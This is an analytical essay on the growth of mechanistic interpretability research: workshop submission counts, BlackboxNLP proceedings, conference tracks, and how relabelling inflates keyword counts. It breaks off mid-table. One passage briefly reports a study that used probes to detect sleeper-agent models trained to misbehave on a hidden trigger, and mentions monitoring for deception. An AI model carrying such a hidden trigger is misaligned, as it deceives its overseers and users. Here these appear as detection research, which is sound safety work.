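In June 2026, researchers debated whether mechanistic interpretability had outgrown a workshop and needed its own conference. The most obvious argument for a conference is space, because a one-day event with room for 200 posters can't hold all the accepted papers or everyone who wants to see them. Reviewing is also a strain. The 2026 timetable left five weeks between the deadline and the decisions, and at three reviews per paper, the 742 submissions that were not desk-rejected would have needed more than 2,200 reviews from volunteers.

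A workshop series is also not guaranteed a place each year. Neu and Paquette (2026), the workshop chairs for ICML 2026, report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they received 247 proposals for 44 places, up from about 150 proposals the year before. About 70 survived the first round, and the chairs were confident that all of them would have made great workshops, but they had to drop more than a third of these for lack of space. For returning workshops, they decided case by case whether to invite the same organisers back or let a new group try the topic. A series could therefore lose its place when interest in it is highest.

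Explainable AI, a neighbouring field, already has an annual World Conference with its own review process and proceedings published by Springer, according to a notice from GDR IASIS, a French research network. Authors there can present and formally publish their work through the same meeting, unlike authors at the non-archival Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop.

The main argument for keeping the workshop at ICML is that it can reach researchers who work on other topics. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno call the subject a "cross-cutting area" that bears on many other topics at ICML. Researchers who train models or study learning theory can attend a workshop at a conference they are already going to, but few would travel to a separate interpretability meeting. Nanda made a related point about a different event in a comment on a funding request on the grants platform Manifund. He argued that workshops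 at top conferences are an efficient way to form connections, start collaborations and introduce junior researchers to senior ones.

The submission count is also weaker evidence for an interpretability conference than it looks, because it doesn't measure how many authors would give up publishing at ICML or NeurIPS to submit to a new venue. Workshop authors keep that option, but a conference with proceedings would normally make them choose, and many with strong papers would choose the better-known venue. An interpretability conference could therefore open with far fewer than 801 submissions and lose a disproportionate share of the best ones. The 2026 total does show that a one-day workshop is too small for the papers it attracts.

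A meeting can also stand alone without publishing proceedings, as an annual gathering in New England has done since 2024.

### Other dedicated events

The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI) is a one-day meeting for researchers in and around Boston. The call in *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (NEMI, 2024) required only an abstract of up to 500 words, on work in progress or work that had already appeared. The programme for the second meeting, on 22 August 2025, lists 75 posters in two sessions (NEMI, 2025). For the third meeting, on 14 August 2026, Boston University (2026) reports more than 100 submissions and describes the event as significantly larger than in previous years.

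Those two figures measure different stages, but they still put a rough limit on growth. If every 2025 poster began as a submission, the organisers received at least 75 submissions that year. If "over 100" means about 110, submissions grew by less than 50% in a year, while the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop grew 2.5-fold in under nine months.

NEMI draws on one region and requires presenters to come to Boston, so it can't grow as freely as an international workshop. But a 500-word abstract takes far less effort than a four-page paper, so if ease of submission were enough to cause a surge, NEMI should have had one too. This suggests that the larger workshop's growth is partly due to its wider reach, whether that brought in established researchers, newcomers or people submitting manuscripts they had barely read.

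Other events have published even less about submissions. MINT, a workshop at NeurIPS in December 2024, covered ways to understand and intervene in foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks). Its call for papers set a four-page limit and shows two deadlines, 6 and 13 September, apparently because the organisers extended the first. A programme on the NeurIPS website that appears to be MINT's lists 33 posters. INTERPLAY, a 2025 workshop on how language models' behaviour relates to their internals, accepted at least 25 papers, going by its *Accepted Papers* list.

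The computer vision conference CVPR added a workshop in 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, which Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised. The workshop's submission total does not seem to be public.

| Event | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| MINT, December 2024 | 33 | Posters |
| NEMI, August 2025 | 75 | Posters |
| INTERPLAY, 2025 | At least 25 | Accepted papers |
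| NEMI, August 2026 | More than 100 | Submissions |

Only the last row could be compared with the series 143, 320 and 801, and it covers a single year. The other rows show that authors had several places to submit such work, but they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

### Do new venues add papers or divide them?

A new venue adds to the total when it attracts papers that would not have been submitted elsewhere, or when its deadline prompts somebody to write one. The vision workshop was a plausible example. Its organisers argued in their Manifund funding proposal, *The first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, that existing interpretability workshops dealt mostly with language models, and said they knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic work at a vision conference. Someone studying the internals of an image model might never have considered the ICML workshop,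 so their paper would add to the combined count without reducing another venue's submissions.

Other venues compete more directly. NeurIPS scheduled CogInterp, a workshop on interpreting how deep learning models reason and represent the world, for the same Sunday in December 2025 as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. CogInterp's organisers placed its subject between tests of behaviour and mechanistic interpretability, so a paper on how a language model solves a task could have suited either workshop. In 2024, when the mechanistic workshop did not appear at NeurIPS, authors had at least two alternatives there, MINT and a workshop on interpretable AI. Yadav (2024), in *[CFP] NeurIPS'24 Workshop : Interpretability in Action* advertised the latter with separate tracks for regular papers, position papers and previously published papers.

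As that last track suggests, the same paper can also appear at several venues. MINT's organisers accepted papers that authors had also sent to other workshops, provided the meetings fell on different dates. "MICE for CATs", a paper on using a model's internal activity to judge how confident it should be when calling software tools, appeared at both NEMI and INTERPLAY in 2025. "Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models" appeared at NEMI and in a list of workshop posters from ICML the same year.

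Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, even though the Actionable Interpretability workshop, the vision workshop, INTERPLAY and CogInterp all took place in 2025. Submissions rose another 2.5-fold the next spring. If the new venues had mainly divided a fixed supply of papers, the mechanistic workshop should have stopped growing. Competition may have slowed its growth, but the supply of manuscripts was clearly expanding.

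Matching titles and author names across the programmes would show how many of those papers appeared in more than one. It would miss papers whose titles had changed, and for most workshops it could cover only accepted papers, because organisers don't usually release titles or author names for rejected ones.

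## BlackboxNLP and the interpretability tracks of language conferences

BlackboxNLP, the workshop on interpreting language-processing models, has met every year since 2018. It is six years older than the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and began before the term "mechanistic interpretability" was common. The organisers added the term to their list of topics in 2023. BlackboxNLP's counts therefore show growth over a longer period and depend much less on a term that authors were only beginning to adopt.

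The first BlackboxNLP workshop received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people at the host conference signed up to attend, according to the organisers' report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). The host was EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), which is one of the field's two leading conferences, along with ACL (the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics). According to the list of past editions from BlackboxNLP (2026), the workshop has accompanied EMNLP every year except 2019, when it moved to ACL. Because ACL meets in the summer, the 2019 edition came only about nine months after the first.

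### Level proceedings, rising submissions

The association publishes the workshop's proceedings in the ACL Anthology, its free online archive. The table combines the number of entries listed for each volume on the Anthology's *BlackboxNLP* page with the organisers' figures for each edition. "Findings" is a companion publication for papers that ACL or EMNLP accepts but does not include in its main programme. The workshop has often let researchers present such papers as posters.

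| Edition | Submissions | Archival papers | Non-archival abstracts | Findings papers shown | Anthology entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 75 | – | – | – | – |
| 2019 | – | – | – | – | 29 |
| 2020 | – | 32 | 9 | some | 33 |
| 2021 | – | 43 | 8 | 11 | 44 |
| 2022 | 76 | 37 | 13 | 28 | 38 |
| 2023 | 66 | 29 | 17 | 19 | 30 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | 36 |
| 2025 | 99 | 32 | 26 | – | 33 |

*A dash marks a gap in the series. The 32 archival papers for 2025 include the organisers' overview of the shared task.*

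The Anthology counts a volume's front matter (the title pages, preface and programme) as an entry, so the 30 entries for 2023 are 29 papers. Entries also outnumber papers by one in every other year for which the two counts can be compared. For example, *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Alishahi, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) reports 31 archival papers and one shared-task paper, which with the front matter make 33 entries. The 29 entries for 2019 are therefore almost certainly 28 papers.

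The BlackboxNLP volumes show no upward trend in size. They averaged 35 entries from 2019 to 2021 and 33 from 2023 to 2025. The largest, from 2021, had 43 papers. Two of those came through a new submission route, which Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop*. Authors could submit a paper with reviews it had already received from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that the ACL conferences share.

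BlackboxNLP submissions rose by half, from 66 in 2023 to 99 in 2025, but 2023 was a low point. Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues (2022), in *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, reported an "impressive" 76 submissions in 2022, about the same as in 2018. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting year. The implied doubling time is 3.4 years from 2023, 7.9 years from 2022, and about 17 years from 2018. The fall from 76 to 66 came in a year when the arXiv count of interpretability papers rose by more than half, so a drop at one workshop is weak evidence of a decline in research.

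In 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 320 submissions, about three times BlackboxNLP's 99. This comparison is fairer than one between the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's 801 submissions and BlackboxNLP's 33 proceedings entries.

### Where the extra submissions went

BlackboxNLP received 33 more submissions in 2025 than in 2023, but accepted only 11 more. Belinkov, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported in *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that they accepted 29 full papers and 17 abstracts. In 2025, the workshop accepted 28 full papers, 26 abstracts and three shared-task papers. Most of the growth in accepted work was therefore in abstracts, which are not included in the proceedings. Rejected or withdrawn submissions rose from 20 to 42.

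The shift towards abstracts began earlier. Abstracts made up 16% of accepted submissions in 2021, 26% in 2022, 37% in 2023 and 46% in 2025. Authors may prefer them because they are short and non-archival. BlackboxNLP's 2026 rules allow authors to submit an archival paper to another venue at the same time, but they must withdraw it from that venue if the workshop accepts it.

Looser rules may account for some of the latest rise. BlackboxNLP (2020) let authors present published work as an abstract only if it had appeared outside NLP, and an early call from BlackboxNLP (2024) repeated that limit. BlackboxNLP's *Last Call for Papers* (2024) accepted work published at any venue in 2024 or 2025, so a paper at ACL could now also appear at BlackboxNLP. The increase from 8 abstracts in 2021 to 17 in 2023 apparently happened under the old rule, so the new one cannot explain it.

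### Why the proceedings stayed the same size

A shortage of space is an unlikely reason. The proceedings are online, so a longer volume costs little. Posters need room, but the 2022 programme had four talks and 74 posters, and the organisers could have left out the 28 posters of Findings papers if they had needed room. In 2025 they accepted only 57 submissions. The programme ACL published that year also lists the same full papers in both poster sessions, and organisers short of space would probably have split them between the two. The comparison is rough, because rooms differ from city to city and the 2022 workshop had a virtual poster session.

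Stricter selection is more plausible, at least for the years since 2023. The overall acceptance rate fell from 70% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. At the earlier rate, the organisers would have accepted 69 submissions in 2025, 12 more than they did. The published totals do not separate full papers from abstracts, so the change for full papers alone is uncertain. If every unsuccessful submission was a full paper, the acceptance rate for full papers fell from 59% (29 of 49) to 40% (28 of 70). In that case, full-paper submissions grew by more than 40%, but the lower acceptance rate kept the number published from growing. The rate could have fallen because reviewers became more demanding or because more of the submissions were weak.

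Competition from newer workshops doesn't fit the timing very well. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop first met in July 2024, after BlackboxNLP's proceedings had gone five years without lasting growth. BlackboxNLP's 2024 volume was larger than its 2023 volume, and submissions in 2025 were higher than in any earlier year with a known total, so any authors who left were more than replaced.

The two workshops share some contributors. Neel Nanda, who helped organise the first two mechanistic workshops, co-wrote "Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models", a paper at BlackboxNLP in 2023. BlackboxNLP's 2025 shared task was about locating circuits inside language models, a central topic in mechanistic interpretability. Some authors may well have chosen the mechanistic workshop because it is non-archival. That would have slowed BlackboxNLP's growth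 after 2024, but they could also have sent BlackboxNLP an abstract, and the number of abstracts rose.

The main conferences probably took more of the papers. Researchers have long tended to prefer conference publications to workshop ones, but the conferences now have many more places. Before Findings began in 2020, a sound paper that narrowly missed the main programme had to go to another conference or a workshop. Now it can often be published in Findings. ACL 2026 accepted 2,163 papers to Findings and 2,296 to the main programme.

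The Findings posters at BlackboxNLP show how large this effect could be. In 2022, the workshop had posters for 28 papers already published in Findings, compared with 37 papers in its own volume. For 2023, the preface gives 19 Findings papers, but the detailed programme marks 24, perhaps because some authors joined late. Not all of these papers would otherwise have gone to BlackboxNLP, and their numbers don't rise steadily enough to account for each year's change in the volumes. But if half of the 2022 Findings papers had been submitted to the workshop instead and accepted, that year's volume would have had 51 papers, the most of any year in the table.

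### Interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence about the main conferences. ACL and EMNLP sort their papers into subject tracks, and both have had an "interpretability and analysis" track since 2020. Together they published 90 papers in this track in 2020 and 160 in 2023, an increase of 78% and the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout the period. The total for the four years was 477, so 227 papers appeared in 2021 and 2022 combined, close to what steady growth would produce.

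BlackboxNLP's archival papers fell from 32 to 29 over the same three years. To keep pace with the conference tracks, the workshop would have needed to publish about 57 papers in 2023. The growth in interpretability research on language therefore shows up in the conference tracks' reviewed publications but not in the specialist workshop's paper counts.

The 78% figure may exaggerate growth because the count for the last year covers a broader category than the count for the first. In 2023, EMNLP introduced a track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", and Mosbach and colleagues counted its papers as interpretability and analysis, though some may have been about building language models rather than explaining them.

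Their definition is also wider than the usual definition of interpretability. It covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside, including studies of their limitations and robustness. For example, a paper that tests whether a model can answer misspelt questions could qualify without explaining how the model produces its answers.

Even with a generous definition, the conference count took about 3.6 years to double, whereas the arXiv count doubled in about 19 months, growing 3.7-fold between 2020 and 2023. The conference count includes only accepted papers in language research. The arXiv search also covers other kinds of model, includes papers that reviewers later rejected, and relies on terms that were becoming more popular. Measuring how much each of these causes contributes to the difference in growth would require examining the papers.

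### How other researchers used the work

Mosbach and colleagues counted papers as a preliminary step in studying whether interpretability research influenced the rest of NLP. Critics had complained that it rarely showed how to build better models. The study combined three kinds of evidence, and its results bear on whether the growing number of papers was useful outside the subfield.

The first was a citation network of 185,384 papers. The researchers built it from every ACL and EMNLP paper published between 2018 and 2023, the works those papers cited, and the works that cited them. Most papers in the network had no ACL or EMNLP track, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract. They then compared how often papers from different tracks were cited, and by whom.

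Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the track. This result is less certain because the classifier recognised only 42% of the interpretability papers in a hand-labelled sample, and any it missed would count as outside papers, inflating the outside share. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only papers whose real tracks they knew, and most citations still came from outside the track. Of the 2,283 citations in that smaller set, 846 (37%) came from other interpretability papers and the remaining 63% came from elsewhere in NLP.

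A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation. Interpretability papers also had the second-highest median of any track, after large language models, on a measure of how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two others in the citation network.

The second kind of evidence was a survey of 138 people that ran from March to June 2024. Of the respondents, 61% did not work on interpretability. All but five considered interpretability research important, though people who think so are also more likely to answer a survey about it. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without this research, but most did not agree that progress would have been impossible. Respondents who worked in the field rated its contribution lower than outsiders did, possibly because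 they judged it by the ordinary papers they read every week, while outsiders knew mainly the famous ones.

In the survey, a quarter of the answers about what was missing mentioned a lack of big-picture or unified understanding. This was still the most common complaint after the number of papers had grown by more than three-quarters in three years. The analysis included only 42 people's answers, so the exact share means little, but the complaint is a reason to doubt that understanding grew as quickly as the literature.

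For the third part, two of the researchers read the titles and abstracts of several hundred influential papers and recorded their themes. Of the 456 papers from outside interpretability that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed a new method, which is evidence against the claim that interpretability research never leads to improvements. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers from outside the field did not draw heavily on any interpretability work.

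### After 2023

These results describe an earlier stage of the field. The conference counts stop in 2023, and the survey closed seven weeks before the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. Mosbach and colleagues also left out BlackboxNLP, ICML, NeurIPS and the blogs where much mechanistic work first appeared. ArXiv received more than five times as many interpretability papers in 2025 as in 2023, so most of the recent literature is too new to be in their analysis.

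ACL chose the explainability of NLP models as its special theme for 2026. Liakata, Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, report that the theme track received 124 submissions and that the conference accepted 29 for the main programme and 27 for Findings. The track's acceptance rate was 45%, compared with 37% for the whole conference. The 56 accepted papers are twice the number of full papers at BlackboxNLP in 2025.

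The 124 submissions do not extend the series of 90 and 160, because they cover one conference instead of two and went to a temporary track. Mosbach and colleagues excluded such tracks because their subject changes every year. The submissions were about 1% of the 12,148 papers ACL received, but that isn't interpretability's share of the conference, because authors could also use the regular interpretability track. A temporary theme may also shrink the regular track for a year by attracting papers that would otherwise have gone there. A fair comparison with 2023 would count both tracks together and exclude the theme papers that are only loosely about interpretability.

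BlackboxNLP scheduled its ninth edition for 28 October 2026 in Budapest, with a new special track for papers that reproduce established results. The organisers said that some popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for a network with random, untrained weights, and that papers checking for such problems are hard to publish elsewhere. Two years earlier, Mosbach and colleagues had called for more robust and standardised methods.

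BlackboxNLP's instructions for final versions of archival papers include papers from the new special track, which suggests that these papers will appear in the proceedings. If so, the 2026 volume could be larger than earlier ones even if the number of ordinary papers does not grow, and anyone adding it to the series should count the two kinds separately.

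## Changes in what authors call their work

A keyword count can rise because researchers write more papers of a certain kind, or because more of them adopt the same name for it. Relabelling, or giving an existing kind of work a new name, can raise the count even when the amount of work stays the same. Suppose a researcher published a probing paper in 2019 as an "analysis of neural representations" and a very similar one in 2025 as "mechanistic interpretability". A search for the newer phrase would find only the 2025 paper, so the count would rise from zero to one although she published one paper in each year.

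In language research, Khanbayov and Kurban found that the topic label "pre-trained language models" peaked at the ACL conference in 2021 and was then absorbed into the broader label "large language models". Part of the newer label's steep rise therefore probably came from papers that would have carried the older label a few years earlier. Such relabeling is harder to identify in interpretability, because researchers don't agree on which papers the field's newer name covers.

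### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of posts that he and other OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits inside image models from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output and were attracting growing criticism. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the term spread and identifies four meanings it has acquired.

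In the strict causal sense, a paper is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain all or part of how an input becomes an output. Induction heads are an example of such a mechanism. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, find an earlier "A" and whatever followed it. A count based on this definition would include circuit studies that test their claims by intervening on the model and exclude papers that report only correlations. Some researchers require an explanation of the whole causal chain from input to output, which would rule out even induction heads because they explain only one step.

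The wider technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. It adds studies of what individual neurons respond to and most probing papers.

The other two senses concern people. In the community sense, a paper is mechanistic if it comes from the group that formed around Olah's work and AI safety, whatever its method. To sort papers for their history, Saphra and Wiegreffe look at whether the lead authors entered the field through that group or have close ties to the ACL interpretability community. The boundary can be arbitrary. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed activation patching, which swaps internal activity between two runs of a model, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

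Finally, the whole-field sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. A count based on it would include the standard XAI methods and be far larger than counts based on the other senses.

A keyword search finds papers whose authors chose the phrase, and they could mean any of the four things by it, so the count does not match any single meaning. If authors gradually move from the strict meaning to the looser ones, the count will rise faster than any one kind of research.

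### One probing paper, counted four ways

Belinkov and colleagues presented "What do neural machine translation models learn about morphology?" at ACL in 2017. They trained small classifiers on the internal activity of translation models to test whether it contained information about words, such as their part of speech.

The paper is not mechanistic interpretability in the strict causal sense, because a successful classifier shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. It also falls outside the definition based on community, since Belinkov belongs to the older NLP community and went on to help found BlackboxNLP. It does qualify under the two broader definitions, which include any study of a model's internals or the whole interpretability field. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" would miss it because it appeared three years before the term.

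The answer differs for other probing papers. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a property from a model's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes. This intervention probably meets the strict causal standard, though the work came from language research. Obeso, Arditi, Nanda and others trained probes to detect hallucinations, a language model's false statements, and the probes also picked out wrong answers in mathematical reasoning. MATS, a training programme through which many newcomers enter interpretability, lists the paper among its research. The paper plainly comes from the mechanistic community, but its probes detect errors without identifying the mechanism behind them.

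Barez and colleagues use a rule close to the strict one. They count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone does not qualify, but it does once researchers use what it found to change the model's behaviour. In the same survey, they describe probes as among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, so applying their two criteria literally would exclude many papers that use probes.

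### Feature attribution

Feature attribution, the typical method of explainable AI, estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. LIME, published in 2016, does this by altering the input and observing how the output changes, without looking inside the model, so the LIME paper counts only in the whole-field sense. Sawant and Krejčí explicitly excluded such "black-box perturbations" from their review.

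Researchers can also use attribution to estimate the contribution of a model's internal components instead of its input words or pixels. Kramár and colleagues did so in 2024, and their work would fit all four senses. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that, with such work, the mechanistic community has given up its early aim of distinguishing itself from saliency research.

| Paper | Strict causal sense | Any study of internals | Mechanistic community | Whole field |
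|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing translation models (2017) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amnesic probing (2021) | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hallucination probes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME (2016) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Attribution to internal components (2024) | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Attribution research matters for the counts mainly because there are so many papers on it. For 2024, Web of Science listed 85 times as many papers on explainable AI as on mechanistic interpretability. If 1% of the explainable AI papers had added the newer term, "mechanistic interpretability", to their abstracts, the count for that term would have nearly doubled.

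### Rediscovery or a different aim

Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many language researchers never saw it. When they began publishing at academic conferences, language researchers complained that they were repeating old work. Belinkov wrote of one paper that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Others spoke of people who "reinvent" probing or "rediscover" known tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree. For example, they argue that many earlier criticisms of probes, including a lack of causal evidence, also apply to sparse autoencoders.

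Most of the complaints they collect were made on social media about particular papers or posts. These complaints show that repetition happened, but not how common it was.

Mechanistic researchers reply that they have a different aim. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, they maintain that their detailed explanations give deeper insight into a model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability into three threads with different aims, placing feature attribution outside the mechanistic thread but probes inside it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more demanding, requiring a mechanistic explanation to concern the model itself, refer to things really present in it, trace the causal process from end to end, and be falsifiable. A month later, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*,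 described the field as explaining trained networks by uncovering their underlying mechanisms, which leaves open whether probes count as mechanistic.

The reply has some merit. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads do, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them interact. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this went beyond existing work.

The two positions lead to different counts. If the critics are right, recent papers that use older methods belong in the same series as the probing and neuron studies of the 2010s. That series starts well above zero, so it grows more slowly. Papers that repeat earlier findings would also make the number of papers grow faster than the number of results. If the defenders are right, mechanistic interpretability is a new kind of research that started from almost nothing around 2020, so its paper count should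 rise steeply.

If a higher standard of explanation makes the field new, as its defenders argue, then a count of the field should include only papers that meet that standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that current mechanistic research rarely mentions causality, so this count could be much smaller than the number of papers labeled mechanistic.

### Calls for papers with room for everyone

A workshop's organisers decide what kinds of work its submission count can include. In 2024, the organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited any work that brought researchers closer to a principled understanding of model internals, even if it was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. Their call listed six topics, plus anything else that authors could convincingly argue moved the field forward. It also welcomed software, datasets, tutorials and position pieces.

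In the 2024 call, the organisers still treated some neighbouring methods as separate from mechanistic interpretability. They asked where it was more useful than baselines such as linear probing, and named representation engineering, which reads and edits concepts in a model's internal activity, as a "non-mechanistic" rival. A year later, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop defined the field as work that improves researchers' ability to use networks' internal states to understand them, and said they would take an "expansive view" of what would further it. A probing paper readily fits that definition. Nanda, who helped organise the workshop in both years and leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes". For 2026, the workshop's organisers invited work on "all aspects"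 of the subject.

These calls made it easy for authors to submit relabelled work, but the wording alone cannot explain why submissions rose from 143 to 801, because the 2024 call was already open to almost any study of model internals. More researchers doing such studies may have known about the workshop and thought of their work as mechanistic.

Researchers had reasons to start thinking of their work as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways to do good, had given millions in grants for mechanistic research. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who had not yet started a PhD which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability. Many established language researchers also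 adopted the term to show they were engaging with the newer community.

Authors at BlackboxNLP have less need to call their work "mechanistic interpretability". The workshop's 2025 call lists attribution, mechanistic interpretability and probing as separate topics, so authors can submit probing work under its own topic. This could be one reason why a workshop with "mechanistic interpretability" in its name grew faster than BlackboxNLP, although no one has compared the two workshops' papers by method.

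### Research on internals under other names

Some authors study a model's internals without calling their work interpretability. They may work on steering, model diffing (comparing the internals of two models, such as one model before and after further training), or white-box monitoring (reading a model's internal activity while it runs to look for signs of deception or other problems). Barez and colleagues include all three in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, but a paper on any of them may well name only the method.

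Neither "Extracting latent steering vectors from pretrained language models" (2022) nor "Activation addition: Steering language models without optimization" (2023) has the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in its title. A search for that phrase would find these papers only if their authors had put it in the abstract.

Researchers who write about monitoring have even less reason to mention interpretability. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes on models trained to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger. Barez and colleagues report that the probes scored above 99% at detecting whether the trigger was active, where 50% is guessing. A reader interested in AI security might never think of this as interpretability.

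The 2024 workshop call described representation engineering, which includes steering, as non-mechanistic, but by 2026 Sawant and Krejčí listed steering vectors among the mechanistic methods in their review. A search built from today's list of methods will therefore find older papers that their authors would not have called mechanistic at the time. The yearly counts are still consistent if the search uses the same list for every year.

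If this drift is growing, a phrase search understates the growth of research on internals. It may grow because some researchers care more about how their work can be used. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who put immediate safety uses, such as steering and monitoring, ahead of a complete understanding of the model, and these researchers may well prefer titles that name the use. That would offset some of the relabelling in the other direction, though nobody has estimated how much.

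### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They show a field in which a new label spreads while the research itself also grows.

| Kind of paper (invented numbers) | Year 1: all papers | Year 1: with label | Year 2: all papers | Year 2: with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | 100 | 70 | 250 | 200 |
| Probing | 300 | 30 | 400 | 200 |
| Feature attribution | 600 | 0 | 650 | 50 |
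| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **1,300** | **450** |

A keyword search would show 4.5-fold growth. Circuit analysis grew 2.5-fold, research on internals (circuits and probing together) grew 1.6-fold, and interpretability as a whole grew 1.3-fold. All four figures are correct, and a writer could present any of them as the growth of the field.

Applying the first year's labeling rates to the second year's papers separates growth in research from wider use of the label. In the first year, 70% of circuit papers, 10% of probing papers and no attribution papers used the label. At those rates, 175 circuit papers and 40 probing papers would have used it in the second year, for a total of 215. Growth in research therefore raised the count from 100 to 215, and wider use of the label raised it from 215 to 450, so each slightly more than doubled the count.

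### Three tests for relabelling

The simplest test is to track old and new terms together. A searcher combines phrases such as "mechanistic interpretability", "probing", "saliency" and "feature attribution" in one query, runs it for each year, and compares the total with the count for the new label alone. If the label grows much faster than the total, it is probably spreading to existing kinds of work. Jacovi combined terms this way to search for explainable AI papers, but his keywords don't include "probing", so the list would need additions. He also observed that authors had recently converged on shared keywords, which makes newer papers easier to find than older ones, so a combined search can also exaggerate growth.

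Khanbayov and Kurban come closest to showing whether one name simply replaced another. Papers labeled "mechanistic interpretability" multiplied at the five conferences they studied, but they found "no analogous topic declining to compensate". Papers with the older label "interpretability" also increased, to 4.4 times their 2022 level. Both findings are evidence against simple replacement.

It does not rule out a large amount of relabelling, though. In a growing field, an older label can lose papers to a newer one and still hold steady. In the invented example, the number of papers without the label falls only from 900 to 850, even though about half of the label's growth comes from wider use. Khanbayov and Kurban also did not combine the old and new labels into one series, and they caution that their method is sensitive to differences in terminology between conferences. Some papers on mechanistic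 interpretability may also have received the general label, which would make the two trends less independent than they look.

A combined count can also overstate how far use of the label has spread. In the invented figures, the total rises 1.3-fold and the number of papers using the label rises 4.5-fold, so the test would suggest that use of the label had spread about 3.5-fold. The true figure is 2.1-fold, because circuit analysis, where most authors already used the label, grew faster than everything else. Correcting for this requires knowing which methods the papers use.

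The second test is therefore to classify papers from several years by method, using one fixed scheme. The sample must come from a list that doesn't depend on the label, such as all the papers at one conference. Two people would read each abstract with the year and the words "mechanistic interpretability" removed, and record whether the paper examines the model's internals, intervenes on them, or only attributes the output to parts of the input. They would also report how often they disagreed. The results would fill in a table like the invented one.

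Measuring the trend by reading a sample of papers would take considerable work. If 2% of a conference's papers concerned interpretability, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them, and chance could easily make it 12 or 28. Software could screen a larger set first, but researchers would need to check its errors for each year. The classifier that Mosbach and colleagues trained missed more than half of the interpretability papers in their test sample, and if that rate changed as vocabulary changed, it would produce a false trend.

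The third test is to check what authors published before they used the label. Some will have no earlier papers, and others will have worked on different subjects. Those who had already published on probing or attribution are the most likely to have relabelled their work, although some of them will have taken up new methods along with the new name. Unlike a classification by method, this test can also identify newcomers who use old methods. For example, a student who calls a first probing paper mechanistic is using a new name for an old method, but is also an addition to the field.

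Publication records don't show earlier work that people posted on forums, and authors with common names are easy to confuse. Saphra and Wiegreffe did something similar to this test when they sorted papers by their lead authors' backgrounds, but they did it to write a history and give no totals.

No published study appears to have applied the second or third test to mechanistic interpretability, so the size of the relabelling effect is unmeasured. A small team could start with the workshop's 93 accepted papers from 2024, classify them by method, look up their authors' earlier publications, and do the same for a sample from 2026.

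## Duplicate, low-effort and AI-written submissions

Besides relabelling, a count can grow because one study enters it several times or because authors submit manuscripts that took almost no work. The chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop have published enough about their submissions to put rough limits on how much such submissions affect that workshop's count.

### One paper, several entries

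Suppose a researcher finishes a paper about a circuit in a language model early in 2026. She posts it on arXiv and submits it to ICML, which rejects it. In May she submits it to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which accepts it, and to NeurIPS, which rejects it. She then submits it to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which publishes it the following year.

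| Step (invented paper) | Submission to a reviewed venue | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprint | – | Yes |
| ICML, rejected | Yes | – |
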